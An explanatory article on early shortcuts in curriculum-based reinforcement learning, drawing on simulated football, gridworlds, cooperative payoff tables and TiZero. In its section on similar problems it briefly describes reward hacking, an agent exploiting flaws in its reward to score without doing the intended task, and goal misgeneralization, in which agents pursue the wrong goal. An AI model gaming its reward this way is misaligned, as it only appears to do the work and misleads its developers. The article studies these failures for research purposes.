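# Early shortcuts in curriculum-based reinforcement learning

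## Training an agent in stages

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Developers often run this training in stages, with easy tasks first and the real task last. An early shortcut is a strategy that scores well in an easy stage but badly in the final one. A program that practises such a strategy for too long may learn the real task more slowly, or never learn it. Developers accept this risk because training on the real task from the start often fails outright.

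*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator with practice scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, one player starts inside the penalty box with the ball, facing an empty goal. The full game is 11 against 11 and lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes at ten steps a second. A developer who wants an agent to win full matches might first train it to score from close to a weakly defended goal, then start it farther away, strengthen the defence, and finally train it on full matches. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a football team trained in much this way.

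### The basic terms

The agent is the program that plays. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose its next action from what it observes. The football simulator has 19 actions, including eight running directions, three kinds of pass, a shot and a sliding tackle. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action. Here it is +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. The return is the sum of rewards over one attempt, or episode, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return.

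An agent that always takes the action with the best results so far never learns how good the others are. Exploration means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares it to finding the way to a supermarket in a new neighbourhood. Someone who sticks to the first route that works avoids detours but never discovers a shorter route. One common rule is to take the best action found so far nine times in ten and a random one otherwise.

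Algorithms also differ in which experience they learn from. On-policy learning uses only recent experience from the current policy, then discards it. Other algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards that they sample repeatedly. On-policy methods are usually more stable when the policy is a neural network, but Plaat warns of "tunnel vision", in which the agent learns only from the part of the game its policy leads it to see.

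In self-play, the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from self-play without using human games, overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training.

### Why direct training can fail

Suppose that to score from kick-off, an untrained agent choosing actions at random must win the ball, carry it upfield, get past the defence, and put the shot in. If it has a one-in-ten chance at each (an invented figure), the chances multiply, and it scores on average once in 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 matches. At 3,000 steps a match, that is 30 million steps per goal. Kurach and colleagues measured about 140 million steps a day on a six-core machine, so each goal would take about five hours of simulation.

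The long training time is a smaller problem than the lack of information in most updates. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 1,000 matches, about nine updates in ten use a batch without a single goal. Ignoring goals conceded, every return in such a batch is zero, so the algorithm can't distinguish a good pass from a bad one. If the agent instead starts in front of the goal and only has to shoot, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a batch of 1,000 attempts contains about 100 goals to learn from.

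A reward is sparse when very few of the things an agent might do will earn it. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa et al., 2017) describes the extreme case, in which an agent that never reaches the goal receives no reward and cannot improve its policy.

The football simulator offers a plain reward for goals and a denser one that adds 0.1 the first time the team brings the ball into each of ten zones on the way to the opponent's goal. Kurach and colleagues trained agents on full matches with each reward. After 50 million steps against the easy opponent, PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, reached an average goal difference of 0.09 with the plain reward and 8.71 with the denser one. Ape-X DQN, which uses a replay buffer, did about as well with either reward after 500 million steps (8.16 plain, 7.06 dense). None of these runs used a curriculum, but they suggest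 that a shortage of informative attempts was the bottleneck for PPO.

There is theory to go with this. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, solved a very small model in which an agent picks one number per episode and scores by its closeness to a target. In the dense version every guess carries information about which way to move, and learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. Starting a hundred times farther away hardly matters. In the sparse version the reward is a narrow bump around the target. If *d* is the starting distance measured in widths of that bump (random exploration widens it a little), then for an agent that starts well outside the bump, learning time grows roughly as

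e^(*d*²/2) / *d*².

Increasing *d* from 4 to 6 multiplies the training time by nearly ten thousand. Curricula helped only marginally in the dense version, but in the sparse version the agent sometimes could not learn without one.

The agent in the same model can fail in a second way. If it is also penalized for effort and starts far from the target, it may settle on doing nothing, which Vastola and colleagues call quitting. The curricula that worked began with an effectively wide target, so that doing nothing was not a stable solution, and narrowed the target as the agent improved.

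*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) extended the model to sequences of actions. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent had to hit the target, but hardly at all with the number of time steps. This suggests that the length of a football match is not the main reason it is slow to learn. A late reward only added a comparatively short phase at the end of learning, in which the agent, already reaching the target, straightened its path. Both models are far simpler than football, because the agent commits to its actions in advance and cannot react to anything that happens during the episode. They explain why sparse reward slows learning so much, but they can't be used to estimate how many steps a real agent needs.

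*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) reports a small experiment with six environments of increasing difficulty. An agent that trained only on the hardest succeeded in 0% of its test episodes. Agents that started at any of the first four environments and worked up to the hardest all reached 100%. An agent that started at the fifth also scored 0%, so a curriculum can fail if its first environment is too hard. The experiment covered only one family of environments, which may partly explain why every result was either 0% or 100%.

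### What a curriculum is, and what changes in it

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of a curriculum as a graph. Its nodes are sets of experience, its arrows show which sets must come before others, and all its paths end in one target task. In practice, most curricula are lists of tasks. Each task is a stage, and the last is the target stage. The paper's example is Quick Chess, a children's game that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, adds the king, and continues through versions with larger boards and more pieces to ordinary chess.

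Whether a curriculum has helped depends partly on how researchers measure the benefit. They can compare final performance on the target task, or the time the agent needs to reach a given score on it. They can also choose whether to count the hours spent in earlier stages, and a curriculum that looks fast without those hours may look slow once they are included.

Almost any part of a task can vary from stage to stage, and the starting position is a common choice. Florensa and colleagues begin near the goal and work outwards, choosing starting points from which the agent succeeds only some of the time, because it learns little when it always succeeds or always fails. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) varies the starting position of a robot arm on a cabinet task with four sub-tasks. In football, the developer can also adjust the opponent. The simulator's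 built-in team has a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 that changes how quickly it reacts and decides, with suggested values of 0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. The developer can also increase the number of players, from one attacker facing an empty goal, to three attackers against a defender and a keeper, to full teams.

Other curricula change the reward. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), a two-legged robot first learns to walk with no ball present, then learns to imitate a human kick while the reward for aiming stays at zero. The shooting reward starts only after that and rises linearly over 5,000 training iterations.

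Curricula for agents built on language models usually vary the difficulty of the problem. *BuggyMLE* (2026) describes a coding agent that repairs bugs researchers have inserted into machine-learning programs. Its first reinforcement stage uses bugs that touch one to five blocks of code, while the hardest tasks involve 30 or more. In the first stage, the agent earns reward when the program's performance recovers, because on easy tasks recovery coincides with a real repair. In later stages, the reward comes from a language model that judges the agent's progress.

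### How an agent moves up

The simplest promotion rule is to train the agent for a fixed number of episodes and then move it to the next stage. Many developers instead wait until its score stops rising.

With a promotion threshold, an agent moves to the next stage once it performs well enough. In *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal* (2018), an agent learning to navigate a mapped area moved up a stage whenever it reached its destination on 80% of attempts. Its routes were at most 5 metres long in the first stage and up to 403 metres in the last.

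A third approach raises the difficulty gradually instead of in distinct stages. To train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a language model, the chip maker NVIDIA first measured how often the model already solved each training problem. The company then drew problems from a bell curve over those pass rates and steadily moved the curve's centre from easy to hard, which changed the mix of problems in each batch.

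Mixing trains the agent on tasks from several stages at the same time. Even then, a learning order can emerge on its own. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a small network that learns from problems of mixed difficulty. When difficulty increases smoothly across the problems, progress on easier ones provides the learning signal for slightly harder ones. When there are large gaps in difficulty, performance plateaus for long periods and then jumps.

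### Where the idea comes from and who uses it

Animal trainers had the idea first. They called it shaping, and rewarded a rough approximation of the trick before demanding more. Accounts of the idea in machine learning usually start with Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on neural networks that learned grammar, which argued for "starting small". Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the term curriculum learning in 2009 and showed gains from ordering examples in image classification and language modelling. By 2020 there was enough work on curricula in reinforcement learning for Narvekar and colleagues to survey it. They observe that landmark game-playing systems such as TD-Gammon and AlphaGo had used curricula implicitly, most obviously through self-play.

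Staged training is common in 2026. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends starting a legged robot on level ground at modest speeds before adding rough terrain and pushes. NVIDIA used its sliding bell curve again for the larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on tasks ranging from mathematics to office work. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an app-operating agent trained first with feedback on every word, then with feedback on single responses, and finally with a reward only at the end of a whole task. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that language-model developers have adopted all three older methods: scheduling problems by difficulty, starting closer to the goal, and moving from dense rewards to sparse ones.

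### The assumption underneath

The benefit of an early stage is sometimes easy to trace. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) reports on language models that write weather reports using software tools. One group practised component skills before the full task, and the other went straight to it. Late in training, 2.4% of the smaller staged model's tool requests failed, compared with 21.5% for the smaller model that went straight to the full task. For the larger model, the figures were 0.3% and 0.9%. The staged models also got extra training, which accounts for some unknown part of the gap. Still, the early stage clearly helped because it taught the models to fetch the data they needed to write the reports.

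In *Vision-Based Dribbling for Humanoid Soccer via Privileged Representation Learning* (2026), the policy saved after an early stage performs poorly once obstacles appear on the pitch. This is to be expected, since the policy has not yet trained with obstacles. It becomes a problem if later training has to undo the early habits before it can make progress. Narvekar and colleagues use the term negative transfer for cases where experience of one task makes the agent worse at another, and they advise choosing intermediate tasks that avoid it.

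Every curriculum is based on the assumption that what the agent learns early will be useful later. Promotion rules don't protect against early shortcuts, because they measure only how often the agent succeeds in the current stage. Two agents can reach a threshold of 80% with different strategies, only one of which still works against a stronger defence.

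## What makes an early strategy a shortcut

To tell a bad strategy from a hard task, a developer has to compare the agent's performance in each stage with the best that any policy could achieve there. Suppose an agent scores on nine attempts in ten against a weak defence and on one in twenty against a full team. A full team is harder for any agent to score against, so the drop alone doesn't show that this agent learned a bad strategy.

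Suppose J_k(π) is the average score of policy π in stage k, and J_k* is the highest average score any policy can reach there. The difference, J_k* − J_k(π), is the policy's regret in that stage. A policy is an early shortcut if its regret is small in an early stage and large in the target stage. The developer has to decide what counts as small and large. It would be reasonable to call regret small if the policy scores within 5% of the best score in the early stage, and large if it scores below half the best score in the target stage, as long as the developer sets these thresholds before looking at the results.

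Nobody knows the best possible score in a game as complex as football, so researchers have to use the score of the best policy found so far instead. This can hide a shortcut, because if every agent trained so far runs straight at the goal, that strategy looks like the best an agent can do.

Whether a strategy counts as a shortcut also depends on the target task. The same run is a shortcut if the agent is training for full matches, but a good strategy if the final stage also has a weak defence.

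### A two-action example

In this example, an agent attacks once per episode and can either rush at the goal or try a passing move. The table gives its chance of scoring, using invented numbers.

| | Stage one | Target stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Pass | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Rushing is the best option in stage one, so its regret there is zero. In the target stage, rushing scores at a rate of 0.05 and passing at 0.40, so the regret of rushing is 0.35. Rushing is therefore an early shortcut under any reasonable thresholds.

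The chance of scoring from a rush falls by 0.85 between the two stages. Of that drop, 0.50 comes from the second stage being harder, since the chance of scoring with the best available option also falls, from 0.90 to 0.40. The remaining 0.35 comes from using the wrong strategy.

An agent that rushes on a fraction p of its attacks scores 0.50 + 0.40p in stage one, so with a promotion threshold of 80%, it must rush at least 75% of the time to move up. An agent that always passes, which is what the developer ultimately wants, never leaves stage one. An agent that just meets the threshold will score on about 14% of its attacks in the target stage. Raising the threshold to 88% makes this worse, because the agent must then rush at least 95% of the time, and its target-stage score drops to about 7%.

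Whether the agent keeps rushing after promotion depends on how it explores as well as on the payoffs. If it tried each option 100 times in the target stage, it could expect about 5 goals from rushing and 40 from passing, which would make it clear that passing is better. But an agent that explores too little may never try passing that often.

### Crowding out is a separate claim

An agent can carry a shortcut into the target stage and drop it after a little training, in which case the shortcut does little harm. Crowding out is the further claim that practising the shortcut makes the better strategy slower to learn, or keeps the agent from ever learning it. This claim is counterfactual because it depends on whether the agent would have learned the better strategy faster, or at all, if it had practised the shortcut less.

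Suppose two agents start out alike, but one practises the shortcut for longer in the early stage. Both then train for the same number of steps in the target stage. If the agent with more practice scores lower on average over many repeats, the shortcut has displaced other learning. The number of target-stage steps matters because an agent that is behind after one million steps but level after ten million was only slowed down.

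Comparing agents after equal further training doesn't count the time they spent in early stages. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) calls this measuring weak transfer. If that time counted, an agent that spent longer in stage one could fall behind only because it had less training time left.

The same work measures the final score, the time to reach a threshold, and the jumpstart, which is how much earlier training changes the score at the start of a new task. A shortcut alone can make the jumpstart negative. In the two-action example, an untrained agent choosing at random scores 0.225 in the target stage, while a trained rusher scores 0.05. Crowding out would have to appear in the time to threshold or the final score.

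The term "shortcut" is also narrower than "overfitting to early stages", which covers any case where extra early training lowers the agent's later performance. That could happen without a shortcut, for instance if long training has left the network less able to learn anything new.

Of the effects related to crowding out, negative transfer is the best established. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Reset & Distill*, using 24 simulated robot-arm tasks that agents can learn from scratch within 3 million steps. They trained agents on one task and then another, and subtracted the success rate for learning the second task from scratch from the rate achieved after the first task. Across 780 such runs, losses were common and depended heavily on the tasks and their order. They were generally worse with PPO than with SAC, an algorithm that uses a replay buffer.

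The clearest case involved a task named push-wall, where agents that started from scratch succeeded almost every time. Agents that had first trained for 3 million steps on a task named sweep-into failed completely at push-wall, with either algorithm. They then did much better on a third task, so they had not simply lost the ability to learn.

These results show that earlier practice can keep an agent from learning a task it would otherwise learn easily, which makes crowding out plausible. They don't show that an early shortcut was responsible, because sweep-into isn't an easier version of push-wall, and Ahn and colleagues compared earlier practice with none, not long practice with short practice.

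### Problems that look similar

Several better-known problems can produce the same poor result in the target stage, and they call for different repairs.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It can result from a flawed reward signal or from gaps in the environment that the agent can exploit. For example, the football simulator's denser reward also gives credit for moving the ball upfield, so a team that carried the ball through all ten zones and never took a shot would still earn as much reward as a goal is worth. An early shortcut does not require such a flaw. The rusher earns its reward by scoring goals, as intended, but its reward collapses once the defence improves.

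The distinction between shortcuts and other early strategies becomes less clear if one treats the stage-one score as a proxy for the target-stage score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a formal test from 2022, under which a proxy reward is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The two-action example meets that condition because rushing scores higher than passing in stage one but lower in the target stage. Nearly any curriculum would also meet it, because a single pair of policies is enough. The 2026 paper makes the related objection that one can't tell from hackability whether the policy that training actually produces is good or bad.

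Goal misgeneralization is more closely related. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of agents that kept their skills in a new environment but used them to pursue the wrong goal. One agent learned CoinRun, a platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The researchers also built levels where the agent could pass through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" describes what it had learned better than "reach the wall".

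In football, the test would be to have the teams switch ends. An agent that then attacks its own goal has misgeneralized, whereas one that runs at the correct goal but loses the ball to a defender is pursuing the right objective by a method that no longer works.

Timing also differs, because Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent without further training, whereas an agent in a curriculum goes on to train in the target stage. The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In both experiments, however, the coin's position varied from the start of training, so neither shows how fast an agent recovers after long practice on uniform levels. A curriculum that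 moved from end-of-level coins to randomly placed ones would make "run right" an early shortcut as well as a misgeneralized goal.

Catastrophic forgetting is the opposite problem, in which learning something new destroys an old skill. Returning the agent to stage one tests for it. The rusher still scores on nine in ten attempts, while an agent that has forgotten its early training misses the open goal. Protecting old skills can make new ones harder to learn, but that can't explain the push-wall failure, because Ahn and colleagues let every weight in the network change freely, with nothing protecting the old task.

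Finally, the target stage may just be hard. One can test this by training an agent with less early practice for the same number of steps. If it does equally badly, the early stage isn't the cause. A completely untrained agent is a good comparison for push-wall, because it learns that task easily, but a poor one for full football matches. PPO learned almost nothing there from the plain reward, so an agent with no early practice would fail for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

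### Why the simple strategy tends to come first

Running at the goal takes one player and a few repeated actions, whereas a passing move takes several players and a sequence of choices that must all succeed. An agent that explores at random will therefore find the run far more often and have more successes to learn from.

In their work on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues similarly suggested that agents learn a substitute for the intended goal when the substitute depends on simpler features of the environment or comes up more often than the reward. In one of their mazes, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When the researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, including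 the half that were useless.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, turned this intuition into a theory. They started from an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of a network's weights, in the manner of Bayesian statistics, and updates it after every episode. After n episodes, a policy with regret G carries a cost of roughly

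n × G + λ × log n.

The quantity λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the policy's complexity. It is low when many nearby settings of the weights do about equally well. The learner concentrates on whichever policy has the lowest cost. Since the regret term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only with its logarithm, a simple policy with high regret can lead early on but must eventually lose to a complex one with lower regret. The switch comes at the n* for which

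n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret).

A simple policy lasts much longer when its regret is close to that of the more complex policy. Suppose two policies differ in complexity by 100 (another invented figure). The formula then puts the switch at about 9,100 episodes if their regrets differ by 0.1, and at about 117,000 if they differ by 0.01.

In stage one of the two-action example, rushing has lower regret than passing and presumably lower complexity too. Both terms then favour rushing, so no amount of further experience in stage one would make the agent switch to passing.

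Elliott and colleagues tested the predicted order on a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge. A mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the reward shrinks with every step the mouse takes. In the setting they studied most closely, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. The typical agent learned three policies in sequence. It first went up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

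Regret stayed nearly flat for long stretches and dropped sharply at each change of policy. Over 25 runs, average complexity rose from 28 for the up-or-left policy to 126 for the corner policy and 329 for the cheese policy. The timing also fits the theory. Agents kept the up-or-left policy longer when wasted steps reduced their reward less, which is when its regret is closest to that of the better policies. The researchers' fitted formula puts the change to the corner policy at about 740 training steps when the reward shrinks by 3% with each step the agent takes, and about 990 when it shrinks by 2%.

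Agents usually learn the policies in this order, but not always. When the reward shrank by only 1% per step and the cheese was placed randomly in 60% or 70% of episodes, agents skipped the corner policy and went directly from the up-or-left policy to seeking the cheese. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent never learns to seek it anywhere else.

None of these runs used a curriculum. The mix of corner and random cheese stayed the same throughout each run, so the order of the policies came from the learning process, not the order of the tasks. In a curriculum version, the cheese would always be in the corner at first and always be placed randomly at the end. The corner policy would then be a clear example of an early shortcut. It takes a shortest path on every corner level. On random levels, a mouse that moves only up and left can reach the cheese only if the cheese lies in that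 direction, which is true of about 29% of placements, based on counting squares.

A gridworld like this can't show whether practising the corner policy for longer would delay the cheese policy, which is the question of crowding out. Testing this would require varying the amount of early practice while holding the later training fixed. The grid also has no opponents or teammates, and its 14,520 possible states are few enough for the researchers to calculate regret exactly, which nobody can do for football.

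The theory also has gaps. Elliott and colleagues leave open how their idealized learner relates to the gradient-based training that real agents undergo. Their main theorem also assumes that no episode ever returns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. Games of chance violate this assumption. Even the two-action example falls outside the theorem, because a lucky rush in its target stage returns 1, while the best policy averages 0.40.

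A simple strategy can also hold an agent back after promotion, when it is no longer the best option. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses policy-gradient training, in which the algorithm makes actions or outputs more likely when they earn more than the policy's current average. If a network often produces a poor output that earns more than this average but less than the best output, training can stall near the poor one. Full football matches may well fit this description. Most of what a weak agent tries scores nothing, so a rush that works one time in twenty could stay above average for a long time.

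### When teammates still act at random

In a team game, the value of a move depends on what teammates do, and early in training they act almost at random. A pass to a player who wanders off loses the ball, while a solo run needs no help. Researchers call the resulting bias relative overgeneralization. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as agents settling on a worse joint outcome because each agent's part in it works better than the alternatives when its partners choose arbitrary actions.

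*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example in which two agents choose actions simultaneously and both receive the number in the table cell matching their choices.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play A. But if the partner still chooses at random, A earns (10 − 20 + 0) / 3 = −3.33 on average, B earns −4.67, and C earns 1.33. Both agents therefore learn to play C and earn 4 instead of 10. Once both play C, an agent that switches to A alone earns 0.

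If the partner plays A with probability q and otherwise chooses evenly between B and C, then A is worth 20q − 10 and C is worth 2 − 2q. A is therefore worth more than C only when q exceeds 6/11, or about 55%. Both agents start by playing A 33% of the time and learn to avoid it, so they move further from that threshold.

Wei and Luke note that the effect requires at least three actions per agent. With only two actions each, the payoffs form a two-by-two table with the best payoff w in one corner, z in the opposite corner, and x and y in the other cells. For random partners to push both agents away from w, y + z would have to exceed w + x, and x + z would have to exceed w + y. Adding the two inequalities gives z > w, which contradicts the assumption that w is the best payoff.

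The safe move C is much like an early shortcut in that it is the best reply to a random partner but a bad reply to one who has learned to play A. Unlike an early shortcut, C becomes a bad reply because the partner learns, so this can happen in a single task with no stages.

*CURO* (Shi, Liu and Peng, 2022) describes a hunting game on a grid in which agents have to surround a prey and choose the action "catch" together. A joint catch earns 10, and an agent that tries it alone loses 2. With a single partner who catches with probability q, the expected reward for trying is 12q − 2, which is positive only if q is above one in six. If a catch takes three agents and any failed attempt loses 2, each of the two partners has to join in more than about 41% of the time. An agent surrounded by beginners therefore learns to leave the prey alone, and the paper uses a curriculum to correct this.

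Their curriculum begins by removing the penalty for a failed catch, so the agents keep trying until they discover that catching together earns a reward. The researchers then restore the penalty and continue training on the target task. If the agents still fail, the researchers go back and try a first stage with a somewhat larger penalty, closer to the real one.

When there were eight hunters and each catch required two of them, the curriculum worked, and so did WQMIX, an existing algorithm designed to give good joint actions more weight. With 16 hunters and three required per catch, only the curriculum worked. Shi and colleagues then tested the methods on combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft, with an added penalty for losing one's own units. Agents trained with the curriculum won nearly every battle on all four maps, while WQMIX succeeded on one map and two other standard algorithms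 succeeded on none. Each result is based on five runs.

The penalty-free stage could easily have created its own shortcut, because reckless attacks carry no penalty there. But the StarCraft agents seem to have dropped any such habit after training with the penalty restored. They generally lost fewer units or took less damage than agents trained only without the penalty, and still won nearly all their battles. A first stage can therefore do far more good than harm even if it encourages behaviour that is penalised in the target stage.

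The agents' performance also depended on what they carried over between stages. If they kept only their networks, the many penalties at the start of the target stage could push them back to the safe policy. Shi and colleagues therefore also carried over the replay buffer, which kept examples of successful joint catches in the training data while new experience gradually replaced them. Agents that kept the old buffer did better in both versions of the hunting game.

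On-policy algorithms have no buffer to carry over, so the researchers transferred only the networks. They tested two of these algorithms on simulated robots whose parts are controlled by separate agents, with a penalty for moving backwards that was 30 or 100 times the usual size. The transfer helped one algorithm on all four robots and the other on most of them.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to tasks with an explicit penalty for failed cooperation that the developer can reduce. Football has no such penalty, and a misplaced pass hurts a team only through what the opponents do next.

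Some algorithms can also overcome shortcuts without a curriculum. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests algorithms on randomly generated payoff tables where only a few combinations of actions have positive payoffs and the rest have large negative ones. With three agents and five actions each, 5 of the 125 combinations have positive payoffs. Two standard algorithms ended up near the smallest positive payoff, and two others, including WQMIX, reached intermediate payoffs. The paper's method found the best combination every time without starting on an easier stage.

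## Evidence from simulated football

Researchers can check every combination of actions in a small payoff table, but in football they have to train a team, watch it play and compare it with teams that trained differently. The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from TiZero, which Lin and colleagues trained, and from a later attempt at the video game company Electronic Arts to train a similar team in much less time.

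### How TiZero learns to play

Google Research Football lets a program control one player or a whole team. In a 2020 competition with more than 1,000 entries, each program controlled one player at a time, and the simulator's built-in rules moved the others. TiZero controls all ten outfield players at once, while a simple rule controls the goalkeeper. The ten players share one network, which receives the player's number along with the positions of the ball, teammates and opponents, so it can choose different actions for different players.

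TiZero learns with a variant of PPO. PPO limits how far one update can change a policy, and its usual multi-player version applies that limit to each player separately. TiZero's version multiplies the probabilities of the ten players' actions and limits the change in the product, which treats the ten actions as one joint choice. Lin and colleagues think this may help the players coordinate.

TiZero starts training with a curriculum of ten levels, which differ in how strong the opposing players are and where everyone starts. At level 1, TiZero's players and the ball start close to the opponent's goal, and the opponents are slow and tire easily. By level 5 the players start farther out and have to plan a longer attack to beat the goalkeeper. At level 10 they face the whole opposing team.

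TiZero moves up a level when its win rate passes a threshold. Its opponent is a copy of itself from the previous level, which has trained only on easier tasks. This could prolong an early shortcut. If that copy has learned little beyond running at the goal, it may also be unable to stop a run, so the next version can keep winning the same way.

Lin and colleagues supplemented the plain reward for goals with four smaller ones, which all ten players share:

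| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The team controls the ball for one step | +0.0001 |
| A successful pass before a goal | +0.05 |
| Teammates crowd together | −0.001 |
| A player leaves the pitch | −0.001 |

Whatever one team gains, the other loses.

After the last level, TiZero plays full matches against its own past copies and alternates between two phases. In the Challenge phase, it meets its most recent saved copy in 80% of matches and an older one in the rest, until it wins 80% of the time. In the Generalise phase, it can meet any past copy, but the troublesome ones appear most often. If p is the current team's chance of beating a given copy, it meets that copy with probability proportional to

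(1 − p)².

A copy that the program beats 50% of the time appears as its opponent 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Once the program's average win rate against all the copies exceeds 80%, it saves a new copy and returns to the Challenge phase. AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, chose some of its opponents in a similar way.

The Generalise phase could correct an early shortcut such as rushing, but only if some past copy has learned to stop a rush. A team that relies on rushing would then lose to that copy and so meet it more often.

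### What TiZero's results show

Lin and colleagues trained TiZero for 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips, and used match results to calculate a skill rating for its saved copies. The rating rose quickly during the curriculum, to just below that of the simulator's hard built-in team. It then rose slowly during self-play and levelled off well above every other team they rated.

The table compares TiZero with six other teams. TiKick learned from recorded matches and also controls every player. WeKick won the 2020 competition, and JiDi_3rd came third in another competition in 2022. The remaining three are the hard built-in team and two hand-written programs. An assist is a pass that leads directly to a goal, and the last column shows the number of assists divided by the number of goals.

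| Team | Wins | Goals per match | Passes per match | Assists per match | Assists per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85.0% | 3.42 | 19.2 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
| TiKick | 54.3% | 1.79 | 7.0 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| JiDi_3rd | 43.0% | 1.43 | 4.0 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| WeKick | 26.8% | 0.88 | 5.3 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Hand-written 1 | 23.1% | 0.73 | 7.3 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written 2 | 22.7% | 0.64 | 7.5 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
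| Built-in, hard | 15.6% | 0.52 | 11.5 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

TiZero passes almost three times as often as TiKick, and 73% of its passes reach a teammate. Lin and colleagues also show it playing long balls over the defence, crossing from the wings and catching opponents offside. It seems that TiZero no longer relies on running at the goal.

The pass count is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The built-in team passes more than any team except TiZero, yet it wins least often. TiZero's assists per goal are also no higher than those of the built-in team or the better hand-written program. About six in ten of its goals came without an assist, so it seems to have become much better at scoring both with and without a final pass. TiZero also received rewards for passing, so its passing doesn't show that an agent rewarded only for goals would have given up the rush.

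TiZero is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that early shortcuts are permanent, because its team trained through ten levels of increasing difficulty without getting permanently stuck in a crude strategy. A shortcut can still delay learning by weeks, however, and TiZero was not compared with a team that spent less time on the early levels. Lin and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents only in noughts and crosses and a four-by-four version of Connect Four, without the curriculum.

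### The suspicion at Electronic Arts

In *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) wanted to shorten this training, because a game studio can't wait 40 days to see how a change affects its players. Lin and colleagues had not released an implementation, so Baghi and colleagues rebuilt TiZero from its description. To save computing time, they also replaced the part of the network that stores information about earlier moments in the match with a simpler part that has no memory. They released their first results in 2025 and a revised version in August 2026.

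Baghi and colleagues noticed that TiZero's curriculum got harder unevenly, with an especially large jump from scenario 7 to scenario 8. They believed that agents were spending too long on the simpler scenarios, "potentially overfitting to basic strategies" such as carrying the ball into the goal, which work less well later on. This is almost exactly the problem of early shortcuts, but they report no measurement of it. A team could also get stuck at scenario 8 because the opponents there are much stronger.

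The belief also depends on a guess about the win rate needed to leave a level. Lin and colleagues don't give this figure, so Baghi and colleagues assumed it was 80%, as in the self-play phases. If it was lower, the original TiZero spent less time on easy levels than Baghi and colleagues thought.

They replaced the curriculum's constant threshold with one that rises linearly from 55% in scenario 1 to 75% in scenario 8, about three percentage points per scenario. They also set the strength of the opposing players by hand. It starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 per scenario up to the fourth, then by 0.1 per scenario up to the eighth, where it reaches 0.6. The last two scenarios use 0.75 and 0.95. An even schedule between the same endpoints would rise by 0.1 each time, so the new one starts with smaller steps and ends with larger ones.

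The two-action example from the previous section suggests why a lower threshold might help. With a threshold of 55% instead of 80%, the agent needs to rush on only one attack in eight to leave stage one. At that minimum, it scores on about 36% of its attacks in the target stage instead of 14%. The agent can still rush more than it has to, but it has less time to settle into the habit.

Baghi and colleagues made both changes at once and used them for every team in their experiments. No team in the main results or appendices trained with the old thresholds and the new opponents, or the reverse. The experiments compare ways of exploring within the new curriculum, so they can't show whether the new curriculum reduced overfitting.

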